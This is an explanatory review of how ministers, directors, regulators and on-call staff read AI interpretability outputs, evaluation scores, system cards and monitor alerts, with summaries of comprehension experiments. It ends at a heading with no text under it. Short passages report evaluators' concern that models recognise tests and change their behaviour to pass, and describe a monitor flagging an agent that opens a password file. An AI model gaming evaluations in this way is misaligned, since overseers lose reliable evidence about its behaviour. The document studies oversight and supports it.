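# How well non-specialist decision-makers understand AI interpretability results and safety dashboards

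## What decision-makers are shown and why it is hard to read

AI companies and outside specialists produce several kinds of evidence about how AI systems behave: explanations of single outputs, test scores, judgements against risk thresholds, and alerts from monitoring software. Many of the people who have to act on this evidence have no training in machine learning. A minister, a regulator, a company director or a member of staff on night duty may have to make an important decision based on a chart or a paragraph that a specialist wrote. Computer science and the older study of how people read risks and statistics both bear on how well these decision-makers understand the evidence and which ways of presenting it help them decide. Most of the experiments on these questions tested lay people or students and included few office-holders.

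Each kind of evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion, and the output rarely indicates the limits of that conclusion. Unfamiliar vocabulary also makes the evidence hard to read, but it is probably the smaller problem.

### The readers and their decisions

Executives of AI companies decide whether to release a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, testers usually probe the model, engineers fix the problems found, testers probe it again, and then the company decides. If the results are poor, executives may postpone the release, disclose the bad behaviour, or make the model refuse some requests from the general public. The company's directors decide whether to let management go ahead or insist on a pause, based on reports that other people have already condensed.

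Regulators decide whether an incident calls for action and, where the law gives them the power, whether a system may go on the market. In the United States, some of this review happens out of public view. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), addressed to President Trump on 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked him to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier AI systems, the most capable ones. Legislators work more slowly. They choose which companies a law covers and which risks it names, and they face what Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls an evidence dilemma: legislating early may lock in a bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed.

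On-call staff have the least time. Within minutes of an alert, they must choose whether to ignore it, stop the system or pass the decision to someone more senior.

### Explanations of a single decision

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as going beyond observing a model's outputs to try to work out what the model has learned and what makes it behave as it does. An interpretability output is anything that specialists offer as showing why or how a model produced a result. The kinds that officials have most likely already seen deal with one decision at a time.

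Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to that result. It might show that a short credit history counted heavily against the applicant and a steady income counted slightly in favour. For an image, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the regions that contributed most. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £4,000 higher.

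Both the attribution and the counterfactual are easy to read, which is part of the problem. The attribution describes the model's arithmetic and is not evidence that short credit histories cause people to default. The counterfactual gives one change that would alter the result, but there may be a dozen others, some of them easier for the applicant or more embarrassing for the bank. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on over-interpretation, which means drawing conclusions that the output does not support. Saliency maps often look similar whether or not the model has learned anything, and end-users read causes into highlighted regions that the model does not rely on. Machine learning practitioners also over-trust such tools in their own work, so technical training does not seem to fully prevent the problem.

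### Looking inside a language model

Attributions and counterfactuals relate a model's input to its output without showing the steps in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies those steps. To follow its results, a reader needs a rough understanding of how a large language model generates text.

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model that Lincroft and colleagues use for most of their examples. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. At each layer, the list for one token can draw on the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, a final step converts the numbers into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program uses those probabilities to pick the next token, then adds it to the input and runs the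 model again to produce another.

Human readers can't interpret the numbers at a model's intermediate layers directly. The logit lens takes the conversion that normally turns the final layer's output into words and applies it at each layer, showing which words each intermediate state is closest to. The result is usually a heatmap, a shaded grid with layers along one side and input tokens along the other. In the early layers the words often have no apparent connection with the prompt, but in the later layers they settle on the answer.

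Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that lets non-experts run such techniques and tested it in a study with 61 people. They give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". At layer 20, over the word "Tower", the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The model therefore *represents* something about France and Paris at that point, meaning that an observer can recover the information from its internal state. This doesn't show that the model *uses* the information to produce its answer, because later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high at an early one. A model may also rely on information that never reaches the top of the list.

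Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal state. The experimenter first runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and records its internal states. A second run, on the Colosseum prompt, gives the baseline answer, "Rome". In the third run, the experimenter repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the model's state at one layer and one token with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. Lincroft and colleagues moved the layer-20 state from "Tower" onto the last token of "Colosseum", and the model answered "Paris". The answer therefore depended on what that state held. Someone who had seen only the lens, with "France" at the top of its list, might well have guessed wrong about the effect.

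The experiment supports only the claim that putting this state in this place was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts. It does not establish that the model keeps the information only there, or that the same place would matter for a different pair of landmarks. To generalize, researchers repeat the test across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. A patch that changes nothing is even harder to interpret, because the information may lie elsewhere, the prompts may be poorly chosen, or the tool may be broken, and a newcomer cannot tell which. Lincroft and colleagues observe that experts supply these qualifications automatically and that the output does not display them.

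Suppose a board learns from a briefing that researchers have found an internal state in a model that reads as "this is a test". The finding alone shows only that the information is present. A director who concludes that the model behaves well *because* it has recognised the test is assuming, without evidence, that the model uses that information. It is also a mistake to take comfort from a search that found nothing, because the lens used in the search can miss information the model relies on. Barez and colleagues give researchers a similar warning. Research between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but they caution that what can be concluded from its presence still needs careful thought.

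Many models also write out step-by-step text before they answer. This reasoning text is the easiest interpretability output to read because it is ordinary prose, and a non-specialist may take it for a transcript of how the model reached its answer. The model generates it one token at a time, like any other text, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning text can influence the answer. However, this process does not guarantee that the text is complete or that the answer depended on the steps it describes.

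### Test scores and system cards

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Decision-makers see the result as a score, a rate or a judgement against a threshold, often in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. For example, a developer might report that its model answered 80 of 100 virology questions correctly (the figures are invented) and that it judges the model to remain below the level at which extra safeguards apply. Another laboratory could check the score by putting the same questions to the model. The judgement is harder to check because it rests on a threshold that the developer chose and on an argument that skill at virology questions is relevant to making weapons.

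In a guide for evaluators and policymakers, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides safety tests into two types. Model safety evaluations assess only the model's outputs, for example by grading its answers to a fixed set of questions (a benchmark). Contextual safety evaluations assess what people can do with the model. They include red-teaming, in which testers try to break the model's safeguards, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without the model.

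Testers can't carry out biological attacks to measure biological risk, so they use proxies, such as correct answers or hours saved in planning. These proxies can mislead. A model may provide dangerous information that anyone could have found on the internet, or it may score well because it was trained on the test questions. Uplift studies measure more directly how much a model helps people, but their participants differ in expertise. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study, on the models of that time, in which these differences were more likely than access to a model to affect participants' success at planning an attack.

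A score therefore supports claims only about how a model behaves under the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to use results to learn much about behaviour outside the settings that the testers used. Time is one of the conditions that matter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release. NPR reported that SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more. Results from four days' work and a month's work can look identical in a summary table. A score can also depend on whether the model recognises the test. Evaluators worry that models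 increasingly do, and that they change their behaviour to pass.

Evaluators still see some value in the scores. Mallen also said there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research nonprofit, counted evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. A non-specialist therefore has to give the scores some weight, but must decide how much using system cards that, according to NPR, can include little detail about how the testers reached their results.

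### Alerts

A monitor is software, sometimes an AI model, that checks a system while it is in use and flags possible problems. A safety dashboard gathers these alerts, or evaluation results, in one display for people to check repeatedly.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks on its own, tries to open a file of passwords, and a monitor sends an alert with a risk score of 0.93. The score may only measure how closely the activity resembles the pattern the monitor looks for, even though it looks like a 93% chance that the agent is doing harm. To estimate that chance, the person on duty also needs to know what share of harmful cases the monitor catches, what share of harmless cases it flags (the false-positive rate), and how common harmful cases are among all cases (the base rate). The alert may include none of these figures. If harmful cases are rare enough, most alerts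 are false even when the monitor is good.

### Duties that presuppose understanding

Several recent rules depend on somebody reading and understanding this material, and the EU AI Act comes close to making comprehension a legal requirement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, providers must supply high-risk systems (those the Act singles out for their possible effect on health, safety or fundamental rights) in a form that lets human overseers interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that deployers, the organisations that use a system, must give the overseers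 training, authority and proper support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies its requirements only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no test of an overseer's understanding. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, sets out who must write reports and who receives them. Large developers of frontier models must publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute defines this risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also describe how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. With each new model,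 they must publish a summary of the assessments and the results, which they can include in a system card.

Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. They must report any critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours, so someone has to work out quickly what an alert means. From January 2027, the Office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information on incidents. A legislator who reads it is several steps from the people who saw the incidents, and their caveats could have been lost at any of those steps. According to Ziosi,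 SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives company boards a role in AI safety. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and that six companies signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and has to ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said that they would aim to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to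 CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Judging whether management has fixed a problem is harder for a director than learning that the problem exists. The accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so when directors at two of these companies receive reports on the same kind of risk, the reports may not be comparable.

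## How understanding is measured

Many studies of AI explanations rely on people's own reports of whether they understood them. Researchers also have harder tests. The measures below are ordered roughly from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest. Each comes with an example question about a bank's model that refused a loan, where the explanation shows that a short credit history counted heavily against the applicant.

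| Measure | Example question |
|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | How well do you understand why the model refused this loan, from 1 to 5? |
| Recall of what is shown | Which factor counted most against the applicant? |
| Recognising what is not shown | Does the explanation establish that short credit histories cause people to default? |
| Predicting the model's output | Here is another applicant. Will the model approve the loan? |
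| Predicting the effect of an intervention | If the bank changed only the credit history on this form, would the model still refuse? |
| Spotting an error | Which of these five refusals rests on a mistake? |
| Deciding well | Would you lend to this applicant? |

The measures near the bottom are closer to what decision-makers do at work, but they are harder to interpret because more things besides understanding affect the result.

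### Asking readers to rate themselves

Self-ratings are easy to collect. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." Researchers also use ratings for reasoning text. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated each text from 1 to 5 for comprehensibility, predictability and two similar qualities.

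When people rate their own understanding of a display, a high rating is much less informative than a low one, because someone who has confidently misread the output will also give a high rating. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues concede in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* that self-reports cannot reveal a misinterpretation. Low ratings are still useful, since people may stop using a display that confuses them.

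People also judge their own skills badly. In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) gave 205 online crowdworkers a tool that reports how a web link has spread on social media. The participants' ratings of their own mathematical ability had a correlation of 0.02 with their scores on a mathematics test, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Those who claimed more experience of data science did worse on the test and were worse at reporting the tool's figures (a correlation of −0.56 in both cases). A researcher who used these claims to select expert readers would therefore have selected many of the weakest. Some crowdworkers may have exaggerated their experience or clicked through carelessly, so this is not evidence that real data scientists read such figures badly.

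Ratings of the tool itself were a little better as a measure of understanding. People who said they could make sense of its output reported its figures slightly more accurately (0.20).

It is also unclear how many different things such ratings measure. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, surveyed 43 users of prototype machine learning tools. Their statistical analysis separated "I can make sense of the results" from "I can explain how the system produced them", which had a correlation of only 0.33. The 43 users were a small convenience sample for a questionnaire with 39 combined items. Among the 205 crowdworkers the corresponding correlation was 0.74, so people who rated the tool highly on one tended to rate it highly on the other.

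### Questions with right answers

Objective tests of comprehension start with recall. The crowdworkers correctly reported an average of 76% of the figures they were asked for from the tool's display. For longer material, *ReTrace* (2025) graded people's summaries of a model's reasoning strategy and measured the error in their numerical estimates about the text. A reader who fails a recall test has probably missed something that a decision might depend on. Passing is only weak evidence of understanding, because a reader can find the longest bar in a chart and read its label without knowing what the bar represents.

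One test for over-interpretation is whether people recognise what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) gave 200 people explanations of one of two kinds of model and asked them two sets of questions. The first set covered information the explanation stated, and the second covered information it left unspecified. Both sets are needed because a suspicious reader who answered "not specified" to every question would get the second set entirely right without learning anything from the explanation.

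This measure suits ministers and directors better than a recall test does. The director who concluded too much from the "this is a test" finding would have passed a recall test, because her mistake was about what the finding did not establish.

Any test with a fixed set of answers also needs a correction for guessing. Suppose a reader knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. The share that the reader gets right is then p = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for *k* gives the correction:

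(p − c)/(1 − c)

Two studies can report the same score for readers who understood quite different amounts, because guessing raises scores more when questions have fewer options. Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40%, on questions with two options, and (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, on questions with four.

The correction for guessing assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, which is rarely true. A shared misconception can push a group's score below chance and make the corrected score negative. The correction is also unreliable for one person on a short test. Someone who guesses on ten two-option questions will get seven or more right about 17% of the time.

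The right value of *c* depends on the cases as well as on the number of options. If the model approves 80 of the 100 loans in a test, a participant who always answers "approve" scores 80%. With *c* set at 50%, the formula would imply that this participant knew 60% of the answers.

### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, researchers show readers a new input and ask them to predict the model's output. This tests whether readers can apply an explanation, not just recall it, because the explanation doesn't state the answer.

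People can predict a model's output well without understanding the model. If the model is usually right, participants who know the subject can ignore the explanation and work out the correct answer themselves. Others may notice a pattern that happens to accompany the output. One check is to ask participants for the model's rule as well as their prediction. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 participants predicted which of two classes an AI would choose, then described the feature they thought it used. Only 37 named the right feature, and 126 named something else. Even among the 51 who saw fully correct explanations, only 14 named it. Some of the others may have had a sense of the rule that they couldn't put into words.

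Asking readers how changing an input would affect a model's decision can separate those who know what the model uses from those who have only noticed a pattern. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and most of the applicants it refuses live in a few postcodes where incomes are lower. A reader who believes that the model uses postcodes will predict most refusals correctly, but will be wrong about what happens when the tester changes the postcode on a form and leaves the income the same.

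For a language model, the tester could describe the set-up of Lincroft and colleagues' landmark experiment and ask which city the model will name after the patch. A director who approves a proposed fix makes the same kind of prediction, since she expects a change to one part of the system to change its behaviour. Such predictions are difficult to test because somebody must carry out the intervention to find the right answer.

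### Spotting errors and deciding well

A reader's understanding of AI advice matters most when the advice is wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) describes a study in which non-experts tended to trust incorrect diagnostic advice, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes. A score for spotting errors is incomplete without the cases in which the AI was right, because a participant who rejected every diagnosis would catch every error.

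In a hypothetical example, an AI advises on 100 cases with two options each and is right in 80. Because there are only two options, a reader who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one.

| Reader | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80% |
| Careful | 72 | 8 | 80% | 84% |
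| Random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68% |

The trusting reader gets 76 cases right by accepting good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. That makes 80%, the same as the AI alone, so the reader's involvement has not improved accuracy. The careful reader gets 84 right, 72 by accepting good advice and 12 by rejecting bad advice. The random reader, who rejects one answer in five regardless of the case, does worse than the AI.

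Agreement with the AI does not show how well a reader understands its output. Agreement is highest for the trusting reader, who adds nothing, and identical for the careful and random readers, whose scores are 16 points apart. The trusting reader would probably also score highest on a trust questionnaire. Broniatowski and colleagues still list agreement among their measures because they assume people will side with a model more often when its output is interpretable and explainable. But they also expect people who understand the output less well to defer to the model even when it is wrong, which seems a good reason not to treat agreement as a sign of understanding.

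A reader improves on the AI only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. The careful reader rejected 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, a gain of 4. Improving on the AI gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI were right in 95 cases out of 100, a reader who caught all five errors but also rejected eight right answers would do worse than the AI alone. A display that helped people supervise a mediocre system might therefore not help them with a better one.

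The score also counts both kinds of mistake equally. Someone on night duty who stops a harmless agent may waste an hour of computing, while someone who ignores a harmful one may allow far more damage. A fair test of who decided well has to weight mistakes by their severity.

Decision quality is the strongest measure because it is the outcome everyone wants, but it doesn't isolate understanding. People can decide well without knowing what a risk score means, by following a rule such as "escalate everything above 0.9", or understand the score perfectly and still decide badly for other reasons. Many of the decisions in question also have no known correct answer. No one can judge whether a board was right to release a model until long afterwards, if at all, so experimenters use problems with known answers, which tend to be small.

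### The proxy-task study

Real decisions are expensive to study, so researchers often substitute a proxy task, usually predicting the AI's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from such a task carry over to decisions. They used a problem anyone can attempt, judging whether fat makes up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food.

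A simulated AI answered this question for 24 photographs and got a quarter of them wrong. Each participant who received explanations saw one type for 12 photographs and a second type for the other 12. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar, while ingredient-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues call these inductive and deductive explanations. Either type could reveal a mistake, such as the AI taking churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

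In the proxy experiment, 183 crowdworkers saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 other crowdworkers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| Result | Example-based explanations | Ingredient-based explanations |
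|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: participants preferring this type | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: participants preferring this type | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

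Participants preferred the example-based explanations in the proxy task but the ingredient lists in the decision task. A designer who ran only the proxy task and followed that preference would have chosen the examples, while one who ran the decision task and asked for opinions would have chosen the lists. Yet participants caught only 48% of the AI's errors with the lists, compared with 63% with the examples. Their ratings of their own understanding did not reflect this gap, as they did not differ between the two types.

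Most of that gap was also hard to see in overall accuracy. The AI was right three times out of four, so weighting the scores accordingly gives about 74% for the example-based explanations and 73% for the ingredient lists. People with explanations did much better than people with no AI (46%) and somewhat better than people who saw only the recommendation (68%), but on average no better than the AI would have scored alone (75%).

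Buçinca and colleagues think that effort explains the reversal. The proxy task forces people to study the explanation, and participants in that task found the ingredient lists more demanding. In the decision task, they could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Perhaps a list that looked like hard work also made the AI seem more competent. The study did not test this account directly.

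The evidence is stronger against ratings than against prediction tests. Prediction scores were the same for both types of explanation, so they did not rank the types wrongly, but they also did not show the difference in error-catching. The 64% is also lower than the 75% that participants, who knew the true fat content, would have scored by ignoring the explanation and assuming that the AI was right. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the wording of the explanations and the pay, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

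Eleven people, mostly graduate students, also made the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example-based explanations, as participants in the proxy task had, even though these eight were doing the decision task. Talking through each case probably made them examine the explanations more closely than they otherwise would have. Officials who think aloud for a researcher while using a dashboard may likewise read it more carefully than they would alone.

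### The gist and the exact number

Readers who pay attention to a number may still base their decision on what they take it to mean. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and judgement, people store information in several forms at once. The *verbatim* form is the exact number or wording, and the *gist* is the bottom-line meaning they take from it. Somebody who reads that the chance of rain is 6% may remember the number but go to the beach because they took it to mean "essentially no chance of rain".

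The theory predicts that people make decisions using the least precise description that still separates their options. The simplest gists are categories such as "none" and "some". If both options fall into the same category, people move on to "less" and "more", and only then to exact values. On this account, a board comparing models that failed 0 and 2 of 500 safety tests would see "no failures" and "some failures". If the models failed 2 and 4 tests, the board would see "fewer" and "more", although the difference is still two failures. A director could also easily take "no failures" to mean "safe", which 500 tests cannot establish.

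*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a paper for the US standards agency NIST, uses the theory to distinguish explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as the same. Broniatowski defines an explanation as a description of how a system produced its output, and an interpretation as the output's meaning for the user's purpose. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. He argues that engineers who debug a system need explanations, while users without technical training need interpretations, with no more detail than the decision requires.

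A gist is a simplification, but forming a good one takes knowledge. Broniatowski imagines four programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless. One has an accuracy of 52.4%, which an expert reads as "essentially none", because a coin would manage 50% if the two groups were equally large. Another has an accuracy of 26.7%. A novice would call it the worst, but an expert sees that reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. A third has perfect precision, meaning that every account it flagged was malicious, which an expert finds "too good to be true". The figures are hypothetical and not all mathematically consistent, so they serve only to illustrate the reasoning. According to Broniatowski, experts rely on gist more than novices do, and do better as a result. A minister without the relevant background will also form a gist from these numbers, but it may be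 wrong.

Broniatowski concludes that designers should make a system's output communicate the gist and adapt it to the skills of the intended readers. But one number can support several gists. In his medical example, a model puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5–10%, and the suggested interpretation is that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping. He adds that an experienced doctor might decide for the same patient that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Whoever writes the bottom line for a safety report similarly chooses between "unlikely" and "possible", and in doing so partly makes the decision for the reader.

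Gleaves and Broniatowski's 2024 experiment directly tested the idea. All 205 crowdworkers read a tutorial on how the tool calculated its figures. Some also read "The Bottom Line", which explained what the figures indicated about whether a link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Each participant then judged one of three links, with strong, mixed or no signs of coordination, on a scale from −3 to +3.

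The extra text helped people tell the links apart. The average ratings of the links with strong signs and no signs differed by 1.02 points without it and 2.02 points with it. It did not make people more suspicious in general. But neither group distinguished the link with mixed signs from the one with strong signs, which is the harder judgement and perhaps the more important one for an official with ambiguous evidence. The comparison also favoured the theory, because "The Bottom Line" included new information, such as the score that most links get, and the basic tutorial gave no advice on how to reach a judgement. The benefit may have come as much from the additional facts as from their form.

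Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, came closer to varying only the form. Their participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, took notes and chose an option. A chatbot summarised the notes either as a gist or in detail, and a control group had no chatbot. Each of the two experiments had 54 participants, so each group was small. In the main experiment, people with summaries chose more accurately than those without. The two kinds of summary did equally well overall, and gist summaries had an advantage only when the facts arrived in random order.

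In that experiment, gist summaries made people more confident than detailed summaries did. This may not be a benefit, because more confident participants tended to earn fewer points (a correlation of −0.42).

Broniatowski and colleagues plan to test the theory on medical students and doctors, who will decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to hypothetical patients. Some participants will get a verbatim account of a prediction model, some will get its gist in clinical or computer science terms, and a control group will get no model. In some cases the model's advice will conflict with medical guidelines, so the study could show whether doctors who have grasped the gist are better at overruling that advice. The team had not yet piloted the study when it presented the design.

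## Experiments on explanations of single predictions

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* asked 200 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom separate questions about information the explanations stated and information they left unstated. The participants over-interpreted the explanations most of the time. Of these participants, 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine learning, and in that respect, at least, they resemble many ministers and directors.

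### What the explanation leaves open

The participants read about software that people could use at home to learn whether they had a high risk of a chronic disease. Its model predicted this risk from measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI). For 101 participants the model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. For the other 99 it was a decision tree, which works through a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Both models are simple enough to print in full, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was accurate and that participants' mistakes were not caused by faulty explanations.

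Each participant saw four explanation formats, each with a different disease and patient. For each format, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to determine whether only one of the two statements was true or false.

| Format | What it showed | What it left open | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
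|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A map of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary | Whether those two measurements matter most | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter one patient's prediction | Whether the measurements it names matter most | 53% | 39% |
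| Whole model | The full tree, or the equation with its weights | How measurements combine to affect the result | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model and could be off by a few points.

The bar chart showed participants that the model relied heavily on glucose and less on other measurements. Most of them accepted or rejected the statement that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, although a bar's length doesn't show whether increasing a measurement raises or lowers the risk. They probably relied on what they already knew about diabetes. With the decision surface and the counterfactual, people tended to assume that the measurements shown were the most important ones, but the researchers had picked the two on the decision surface at random from those the model used.

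Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so participants did worse than chance on unstated information with three of the four formats. This may be partly because people expect a test question to have an answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" for only 1.9 of the 8 statements on average. By the table's estimates, they were only somewhat more likely to choose it when it was correct (about 28% of statements) than when it was wrong (19%).

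The researchers conclude that the formats that are easiest to read also mislead the most. They suggest that a clear display makes people feel they have understood more than they have, and that people look for confirmation that what the display shows is what matters. Participants did rate the bar chart and the decision surface as the easiest to understand. But the experiment did not test the suggested reasons, and the pattern itself is weaker than the paper's title implies. On unstated information, the gap between the two easy formats and the whole model could be due to chance. The clear difference was that the counterfactual misled people less.

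Even the counterfactual's advantage may not come from better understanding, because people who fell back on "cannot infer" out of confusion would produce the same pattern. The researchers checked whether less confident people chose "cannot infer" more often and found almost no difference. But that check compares people with each other, so it doesn't show whether some formats prompted the answer more than others. The statements also differed between formats, so some may have been harder.

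The evidence is firmer that participants did better on stated than on unstated information with all four formats. Those who scored well on stated information were no better than others at recognising the limits.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' confidence averaged 72 for answers about information the explanation stated and 67 for answers about information it did not. When the explanation settled the question, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not, but when it left the question open, the people who misread it were more confident. This second difference was clear for the bar chart and the whole model. A chair who asks which directors feel sure of their reading may therefore hear from those who misread the explanation.

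The researchers doubt that printing an explanation's limits next to it would be enough, because any explanation leaves out far more than a caption can list. They would rather pair formats that each show what the other omits, for example by putting the bar chart beside the decision surface so that readers don't have to guess which measurements matter most. They did not test either remedy.

### Letting readers change the inputs

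Another approach is to let people explore the model themselves. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, built four displays to explain an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The algorithm was a weighted sum of an applicant's attributes, such as test scores and grades. The experiment ran in August 2018 with 199 crowdworkers in the United States. Each used one of the displays or, in a control group, saw only a list of the attributes.

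The displays differed in two ways. In the interactive versions, people could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update, while in the static versions they could only browse fixed profiles. The white-box versions included a bar that showed how much each attribute contributed to the decision. The black-box versions showed only the applicant's details and the decision.

Participants then took a 12-question quiz, mostly about what the algorithm would decide and which changes would help an applicant. Anyone can guess that better grades improve an applicant's chances, so a correct answer about grades is weak evidence that a participant understood the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three attributes, so participants could answer questions about them only from what they had learned from the display. For example, they asked what would happen if "Unnamed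 Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70.

| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, closed | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, open | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, closed | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, open | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Averaged over the open and closed versions, people with interactive explanations gave about 1.6 more correct answers than those with static ones and took 4.3 minutes longer. The paper reports a gain of about two answers, apparently because its comparison combines the control group with the static, closed group. Opening up the algorithm added only about 0.7 of a correct answer. It did not make people feel they understood the algorithm better, perhaps because seeing the bar reminded them how complicated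 it was.

Even with the best display, people got more than a third of the questions wrong, and the algorithm was far simpler than a language model. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from interaction and how much from the extra time, because participants could take as long as they liked and the static groups were not required to study for twelve minutes. A director who reads board papers the evening before a meeting can easily spare the extra minutes, but someone who has just received an alert may not be able to.

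None of the displays detectably changed how much people trusted the algorithm. In their comments, participants objected to things that no display could fix. Some were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, and others thought it would miss exceptional cases or wanted to argue their case to a person. A few distrusted it because of the hidden attributes, which were there only for the test. An organisation that publishes explanations to win trust may therefore be disappointed. The experiment did not establish how much trust the algorithm deserved, so it is unclear whether higher trust would have been a good thing.

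Participants with a bachelor's degree got about one more quiz question right than those without one. Those who reported more technical literacy rated their own understanding higher and trusted the algorithm more, but did no better on the quiz. Self-reported expertise was also a poor guide to understanding among Gleaves and Broniatowski's crowdworkers.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

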